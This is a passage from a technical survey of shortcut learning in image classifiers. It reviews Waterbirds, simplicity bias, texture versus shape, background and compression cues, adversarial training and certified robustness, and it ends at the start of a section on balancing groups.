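The network did more than follow the background rule, which would have given it 0% accuracy in its worst group. After one pass through the training pictures, it was close to that, with an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, it labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was only 60.0%, which suggests that it had partly memorised the exceptions instead of learning to recognise the birds.

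A classifier may score poorly on waterbirds on land partly because waterbirds are rare in the training data, as well as because of the background. A classifier that always answers "landbird" would score 76.8% with the training mix. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a study of which features networks learn first, describes this majority of landbirds as a second shortcut. Worst-group accuracy can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the background. It also can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because the groups can't be formed until someone names the spurious attribute.

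### What the loss rewards

A network can learn to classify the birds in Waterbirds without using the background. A perfect bird recogniser would score 100% in all four groups and have a lower training loss than a network that relied on the background. But relying on the background already achieves most of the possible reduction in training loss.

Given the group sizes, a classifier can remove more than two-thirds of its loss by learning only the background. Without using the image, the best it can do is give every bird a 76.8% probability of being a landbird, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.54. If it uses only the background, it can give "landbird" a probability of 98.4% on land and "waterbird" 85.2% on water, which lowers the loss to 0.17.

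Nearly three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 240 pictures where bird and background conflict. A large network can remove that share by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising those 240 pictures. Ye and colleagues note that the average loss doesn't take the spurious attribute into account.

This explains why training *permits* a shortcut. Several other results bear on why training so often finds the shortcut before the intended rule.

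### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. Researchers have often credited it for the good generalisation of neural networks, but Shah and colleagues studied its drawbacks. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. If high values always mean one class and low values the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

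For their main test with images, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every picture in one class had a 0 above a car, and every picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to solve the task, and a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. Four different network designs trained on the stacked pictures all scored 100%. When the researchers replaced the photographs with ones drawn at random from both classes, the networks' scores hardly changed. When they did the same with the digits, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart, which showed that they had learned to use only the digits.

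This choice is arguably defensible, since the digits were perfectly reliable, but in another experiment networks relied on a simple feature that was less reliable than the alternatives. Shah and colleagues generated artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it 100% of the time. Small networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and fell to chance when the simple feature was randomised. When the data didn't include the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Adding a useful feature therefore lowered their accuracy by about 5 points, even on data from the same distribution. The networks trained with the simple feature fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network seems to have done.

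Simplicity bias may also connect shortcuts with adversarial examples. A classifier that uses a single feature is easier to attack than one that uses many, because the attacker only has to change that feature. Shah and colleagues computed a single small perturbation that fooled the classifier on most of the stacked pictures, and 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digits.

The researchers say that applying these results to ordinary photographs is a conjecture. The conjecture requires spurious features to be simpler than core features, which is easy to arrange with digits and cars but hard to check for lakes and ducks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial pictures because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden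 layer.

Removing the spurious correlation may not remove the harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can hurt one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

### Availability

A lake also usually fills more of the picture than a duck does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

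They generate data in which they can set the two separately. Each example has a core feature that indicates the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that does so less often. They multiply each feature by an amplification factor, write it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the results. Since the features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. They therefore measure shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

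Networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias was 0.53 in one plotted example. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear classifiers showed little bias.

They also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. If the network uses ReLU, a common non-linear unit, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *a*·μ. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive feature should dominate once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes that features vary so little within a class that they would almost never be wrong, whereas these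 two are wrong 15% and 10% of the time.

A feature's size in an image can amplify its influence on a classifier. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network favoured the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. Using pictures from Waterbirds, they then kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, or removed the background's colour. Since removing colour doesn't change the background's area, area isn't the whole explanation.

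*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut agreed more often with the true label. Availability and predictivity may therefore be hard to separate in real data, where nobody sets them by hand. The paper's measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one earlier.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found that a network's design also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. They added a small white square to each training picture, at a position that depended on the class, and then tested the networks on pictures with and without the square. Without it, convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and vision transformers the most, and higher learning rates made the drop larger. It is less clear why transformers did worst. In the results,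 the researchers attribute it to the part of the network that encodes each patch's position, but in the abstract they describe transformers *without* that part as especially prone to ignoring the rest of the picture.

### Underspecification

The ink marks and the star-and-moon pictures lead to shortcuts for different reasons. Doctors may have known things about a patient that the photograph doesn't show, so even the best possible classifier for the training data would use their marks. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and would expect every well-trained network to have it. With the stars and moons, the data give no reason to prefer shape to position.

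D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, help determine which of these classifiers training produces. Two such classifiers can behave differently on images from another distribution, and the standard test on held-out data does not reveal this.

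To measure this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which fixes all the random choices in training. They tested the networks on altered copies of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
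| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on unaltered ones, and a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Scores on ObjectNet varied much less, but networks with similar scores made different errors. On average, two networks gave different labels to 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

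These figures only partly support the claim that underspecification causes the failures. All 50 networks did badly on pixelated pictures. Average accuracy fell by 56 points, and a lucky seed recovers only a few of those points. Most of the drop must come from something the networks share, such as the training pictures, the design or a common preference for certain features. However, D'Amour and colleagues say that changing the seed explores only some of the classifiers that training could produce, so a much better one might exist that no seed is likely to find.

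More data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network first trained on 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated pictures rose to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on pictures with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the smaller networks. Ordinary accuracy again varied by only 0.1 points.

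## Which image patterns classifiers rely on

Jo and Bengio proposed an explanation for how a network could generalise without high-level concepts. Training and test pictures usually come from the same source, so they share many statistical regularities that have little to do with what the pictures show. A network that learns these regularities will score well on the test but fail on pictures that show the same things and have different statistics.

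### Filtered pictures

To test this, they needed pictures that look the same to a person but differ statistically. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Coarse waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fine waves carry the small details. Coarse waves are much stronger in photographs, so a picture stays recognisable without many of the fine ones. Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of CIFAR-10:

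- The low-frequency copy keeps only the coarsest 37% of the waves.
- The random copy lacks about one wave in ten, chosen at random but the same ones in every picture.

They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all three. These are the error rates for networks with 200 layers:

| Training pictures | Tested on ordinary pictures | Tested on low-frequency copy | Tested on random copy |
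|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency copy | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random copy | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap, in the third row, was 28.3 points. Networks with 92 layers had nearly the same gap, so depth didn't help. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was 7.9 points.

In the second row, a network trained without the finest waves did almost as well on ordinary pictures as a network trained on ordinary pictures. The coarse waves are therefore nearly enough for the task, but a network trained on ordinary pictures still comes to depend on the fine ones, or is at least disrupted when they are missing.

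Training on all three versions reduced the gap to 1.9 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that these networks had learned concepts. They think it more likely that the networks had become superficially robust to the two filters, and that another filter would open a new gap. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because closing a gap doesn't count against it, even though finding one counts as support. Even the network trained only on ordinary pictures labelled 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so much of what it had learned still worked on filtered pictures. The claim that people can easily recognise the filtered pictures also rests on looking at examples, not on measured human accuracy.

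Surface statistics reveal more about the label in some kinds of pictures than in others. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, built a network component that roughly counts which brightness values occur next to each other, a classical measure of texture. They trained it on a mixture of four digit datasets. A simple classifier using its output identified the dataset a picture came from 74% of the time, but identified the digit only 16% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time. Texture should be far more informative about the label in photographs of animals, because fur and skin differ between species.

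### When texture and shape disagree

Texture here means a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, such as elephant skin or a wall of bottles. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture or by shape. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. That result alone is weak evidence that they rely on texture, because they were trained on photographs and not on silhouettes.

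The researchers therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. In their main example, a cat has the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 labelled the picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks they tested had classified correctly.

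People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Changing the training pictures can change this preference, even when the network's design stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. On ordinary photographs, the right label was among its five highest-scoring ones 82.6% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted pictures by the same measure. As with the filtered CIFAR-10 pictures, the network trained without the easy patterns did far better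 when the pictures changed.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the conflict test on three grounds. The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so they aren't pure texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the network has more texture to use. People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

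The pictures are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks choosing from their full list of labels named the shape's class in only 4% of cases on average and the texture's class in 21%. The published score doesn't show how low these rates are because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

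Kim and colleagues built a replacement in which each picture contains only one cue. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these pictures, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. Because the classes were chosen to be easy to identify from one cue, the result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but not which one it would follow in a photograph that contains both.

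### Removing one cue at a time

A classifier can prefer a cue without needing it. For example, a network might be able to recognise a cat from its outline alone or its fur alone, but give the fur slightly more weight. It would follow the fur whenever the two cues conflict, yet removing either one from an ordinary photograph wouldn't reduce its accuracy. A conflict test can therefore show which cue a network follows when two disagree. A suppression test, which weakens one cue and measures the loss of accuracy, can show how far the network depends on information that the rest of the picture doesn't replace.

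Burgert and colleagues ran a suppression test on 800 photographs, with twenty people for comparison. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

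| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Some researchers conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture. They argue that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training considerably reduces this reliance.

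However, the two most important columns aren't directly comparable, because by the researchers' own measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. When texture was weak, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, ten times as much. When local shape was disrupted, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%, three times as much. By these ratios, the network differs most from people on texture, although a ratio based on a 2% loss among twenty people is imprecise.

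Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage done by an alteration is

1 − J(altered) / J(original),

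which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They compared blur, which weakens texture, with a smooth warping that distorts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

But the earlier result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations, rather than because they equalised the damage. They replaced the tile shuffle with warping, and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur, which weakens edges too. At one typical setting of each, before any matching, four of their five networks lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under warping. Their scale also depends on the measurements they chose, and two alterations that do equal damage to those measurements could affect people very differently. A fairer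 test would match the alterations by how much they lower people's accuracy.

The titles of the 2018 and 2025 papers each fit only part of this evidence. A standard ResNet-50 tends to follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and removing either one impairs it more than it impairs people. Which of the two matters more depends on the removal method and the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, it relied most on texture for satellite images, and more on colour for most of the medical datasets they tried.

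### Small patches and scattered pixels

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that can't use overall shape because it collects evidence from small patches of a picture and ignores how they are arranged. With patches 33 pixels wide, BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for patches 9 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they trained both networks on repainted pictures and tested them on other repainted pictures, the ordinary network reached 79.0%. The 9-pixel BagNet reached 10.0%, evidently because repainting had removed most of the local evidence.

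BagNet shows that local patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet, but the shuffling experiment can't show whether ordinary networks use much else. A 6 by 6 grid divides a 224-pixel-wide picture into tiles about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single tile. After shuffling, a network that used only 33-pixel patches would see almost entirely broken ones, and could do as badly as the basic ResNet-50 did. The texture dispute is partly about words, since a patch of that size can hold a dog's eye and the fur around it, which one researcher might call texture and another local shape.

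Classifiers can also be confident when they see only some of a picture's pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a search for sets of pixels that are enough on their own to keep a classifier confident in its label. A classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person. For instance, if a classifier could confidently diagnose cancer from the pixels of a ruler alone, doctors would know that something was wrong. The number of pixels a classifier needs is often a clue to whether it labelled the full picture correctly.

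A sufficient set of pixels may not be the set that determined the original label. An image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set, and the fooling images showed that classifiers can be highly confident about such images. The method is better for showing that a classifier would assign a label based on meaningless evidence than for showing how it labels a normal photograph.

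### Backgrounds

In Waterbirds, the link between birds and backgrounds is artificial, but backgrounds in ordinary photographs also carry a lot of information about the label. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this for ImageNet in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of the dataset into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and separated the objects from their surroundings. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled roughly 40% to 50% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

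To find out whether normally trained networks use this information, they pasted each object onto a background from another picture. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results were:

- 96.2% accuracy on the original pictures
- 82.3% with a background from the same group
- 76.3% with a background from a random group

The second and third figures come from tests that differ only in whether the background fits the label, so Xiao and colleagues use the gap between them, here 6.0 points, to measure dependence on backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine groups had a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the networks they tried, the gap ranged from 6 to 22 points. They couldn't explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the gap. Neither the finer categories nor the larger number of pictures seemed to be the reason.

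The network's accuracy fell 14 points, from 96.2% to 82.3%, even though the new background still matched the label, so cutting and pasting did more harm than the wrong kind of background. This affects the estimate that about 35% of pictures need their background for a correct label. That estimate uses the pasted pictures with random backgrounds to judge whether the object is enough by itself, and the network may have got some of those wrong because of rough edges or missing parts.

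Plain backgrounds avoid misleading scenery but are unusual in themselves. *How Far Is Too Far?*, a study of object recognition from November 2026, reduces the dependence on any one choice by placing each cut-out object on black, on white and on random noise that is stronger in its coarse waves, as photographs are. (*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses these pictures as controls.)

Average gaps can hide severe failures on particular combinations of object and background. Xiao and colleagues searched a large pool of backgrounds for the worst one for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network give the background's label. A single insect background made the network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, and most pairings do much less harm.

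More accurate networks were better at guessing the label from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can evidently use the background and still recognise the object, and people use context too. Relying on the background becomes a problem when a network gives it so much weight that it misclassifies a clearly visible object.

### Frequency shortcuts

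Backgrounds and textures are easy to think of. To search for patterns that nobody has named in advance, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), returned to Fourier waves. They trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. Then they took one class at a time and followed these steps:

1. Delete each wave in turn from the test pictures of that class, and record how much the network's loss rises.
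2. Keep the 5% of waves whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Reduce the test pictures of *every* class to those waves alone, and see what the network calls them.

A class's waves are called a frequency shortcut if a network shown only those waves still recognises most of the class but also starts giving its label to other images. A ResNet-18 shown only the zebra waves still recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled 11.8% of the other pictures "zebra", up from 0.2% when it saw them in full. When shown only the container-ship waves, it recognised 54% of the container ships and mislabelled 18.9% of the other pictures as container ships.

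Removing texture from the training pictures didn't remove such shortcuts. When training included repainted pictures of the kind Geirhos and colleagues had introduced, the zebra shortcut disappeared, but a new one based on shape appeared for Siamese cats. The network recognised 98% of the cats from 5% of the waves, but when it saw only those waves, it also labelled more than half of all the other pictures Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network uses whatever distinguishes a class most simply, whether texture, shape or colour. Their artificial data support this, since networks first learned the class with the most distinctive waves, whether those waves were coarse or fine.

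Some of their examples are less convincing. The network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.84% confidence, which is a clear error. But they also tested it on drawings, toys and other depictions of horses, counted "zebra" as the right answer, and took its near-total failure to give that label as evidence that it didn't use the animal's shape. This is weak evidence, because horses aren't zebras and stripes are the obvious way to tell them apart.

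They also warn that a shortcut can make a classifier appear to generalise when a new test set happens to contain the same pattern. Their example is fishing vessels, which have a similar texture to container ships. The ResNet-18 labelled 42.9% of them as ships, compared with an average of 36.7% across all ten classes. The warning is plausible, but this test hardly supports it, because there were only 70 pictures of fishing vessels and the difference amounts to about four of them.

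Three of the researchers later applied a similar search to all of ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025). Networks with frequency shortcuts did well on tests that largely preserve texture, including Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet, but badly on sketches and artistic renditions. A good score on a new test set is therefore weak evidence against shortcuts if the new pictures have the same textures as the old ones.

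### Traces of compression and cameras

The way a camera or computer processes a photograph can leave traces that are hard for people to see. JPEG compression, for example, saves space by discarding fine detail and often by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. This changes the pixel values slightly, but the picture looks the same to a viewer. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, showed that such traces affect encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. When they used encoders to search a collection for pictures similar to a given one, the results depended on the compression settings and the camera model as well as the content.

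Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues hypothesise in *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026) that encoders retain this information because it helps to predict the label, since people photograph and process different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. ImageNet's classes also differ in how their files are compressed, but the association is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one).

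They then controlled the link themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and recompressed the training pictures. A chosen share of each class received the class's own setting, and the rest received a random one. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 for each share. As the share rose:

- a simple classifier could read the compression setting from the network's features more accurately;
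- the setting interfered more with the network's recognition of content;
- accuracy fell on the original test pictures, but rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression.

Jo and Bengio had predicted the last result. The test score improves while the network gets worse at recognising what the pictures show, because the training and test sets share a regularity unrelated to content. When every picture had its class's compression setting, the features of two example classes were almost completely mixed, and were separated by compression instead.

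Features from networks trained with a strong compression link also contained more information about resizing and the camera's manufacturer, although the researchers had manipulated only compression. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about compression is strongest in the middle layers and fades in the later ones, whereas with a strong link it keeps growing through the last layer. The early layers thus pick up the traces in either case, and the training data affect whether the later layers discard them.

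Camera settings gave similar results. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. They then trained networks on each set using CLIP's method. Camera type consistently interfered most in the networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and tended to interfere least in those trained on the set with the weakest.

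Under natural conditions, the interference is modest. In one test, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet labelled each test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy differed by 2.7 points depending on whether the training pictures with the same compression as the test picture came from the right class or from the wrong ones. For resizing, the difference was 4.2 points. In a separate search task, the type of camera made a difference of 3.5 points. The largest effects described above required associations many times stronger than those in ImageNet.

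Encoders that learn without labels or captions, such as the DINO family, are less sensitive to these traces. That fits the hypothesis, since their training includes no labels for a trace to predict. However, the missing labels may not be the whole reason. Training for at least one of these encoders also blurs and recolours the pictures, which made an ordinary ResNet-50 less sensitive too.

Sensitivity to faint traces can also be useful. Networks trained with a strong compression link were noticeably better at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs, a task for which the traces may be legitimate evidence.

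Traces like these make it hard to audit a classifier for shortcuts. Looking at the pictures it gets wrong would not reveal them, and the records needed to measure worst-group accuracy by camera or compression are often missing. In the web collection that Stojnić and colleagues used, only about 40 million of roughly two billion pictures still had their camera data.

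## Training against brittle and spurious patterns

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unmodified pictures. Any feature that predicts the label helps lower it, even one that a tiny change can reverse or that fails against a different background. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the training objective. They train on the worst small change an attacker could make to each picture so that the network resists such perturbations. They also give more weight to pictures where a spurious correlation doesn't hold, so that the network relies on it less.

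### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is any change to picture x within the limit, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures the attacker produces. If the inner maximum is close to zero for a picture, no allowed change to that picture can fool the network.

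For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps out of 255, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Run PGD for 7 steps of size 2, to raise the loss of the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step downhill, then attack the next batch from scratch, because the network has changed.

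The attack needs seven extra gradient computations per batch, so training takes roughly eight times the usual computation. Danskin's theorem justifies step 3 because it shows that, at the exact worst-case change, the downhill direction for the ordinary loss is also downhill for the nested problem. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for real networks. The loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

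This changes what a network learns. In the earlier example of the brightness and the ripple, the attack makes the ripple indicate the wrong class on average, so relying on it now raises the loss.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained against a single gradient-sign step at this limit, the networks fitted those particular changes and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks that worked with ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. The main CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times wider than the standard design. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, but it still classified 45.8% correctly under 20 steps of PGD. The protection is also limited to roughly the size of change used in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply soon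 after the changes exceeded that size.

### Defences that failed

Many other defences had better published results, but most were later broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of usable gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

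Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Since this step barely changed the image, the attackers computed gradients as if it did nothing. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradients over many random draws. Models trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

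Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen defences. Their inventors had tested them with attacks designed to break them, but hadn't tried hard enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

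### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem, because it holds against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one from any classifier. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times, has the classifier label every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that this label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂. Then no change with an L2 length below

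R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. In practice they replace p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies labelled "cat", it is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to the nearest error when the boundary is flat. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case. Changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that label 99% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" labels has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If the shift has length 0.5, or two standard deviations, that classifier still labels 63% of the copies "cat", so the majority label doesn't change. At 0.58, it labels only half of them "cat".

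The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it covers large networks, but nobody can compute p₁ exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a safe lower bound on p₁, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Labelling a picture without a guarantee took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, though the method then declined to answer 12% of the time. With 100,000 copies, sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the bound on p₁ stays slightly below 1 even if every copy gets the same label.

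More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to classify. These are the results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures:

| σ | Correct, no attack | Guaranteed L2 radius | Correct, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% without an attack. The radii are also small compared with those of L-infinity attacks. An L2 change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, moves each value by a third of one step out of 255. The usual ImageNet L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantee holds within these radii, but it doesn't cover the attacks that most ImageNet tests use.

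### Current robust accuracy and its cost

Adversarial training still produces the highest measured robust accuracies. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the networks listed on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The table also includes CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

| Test and limit | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all robust networks |
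|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 45.8% of 2017, but the best network still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, compared with 6% without one. True robust accuracy may be lower, since RobustBench relies mainly on the automated AutoAttack, and Tramèr and colleagues found that testing a defence properly requires attacks tailored to it. But the newest network on the RobustBench list dates from 2024, so later ones may do better.

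The losses in the last column are less certain than they look. For most of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel found no published score for the exact design and used the score of a similar design instead. Exact matches alone give losses of 7.9, 4.0 and 14.0 points for the first three rows. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but Bunzel chose scores from the original training recipes over those from improved ones. The 8.5-point loss may therefore understate how far robust networks score below networks with the best ordinary training.

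Ilyas and colleagues would predict some loss of accuracy. If non-robust features help to classify ordinary photographs, a network that stops using them should make more mistakes on those photographs.

### Balancing the groups

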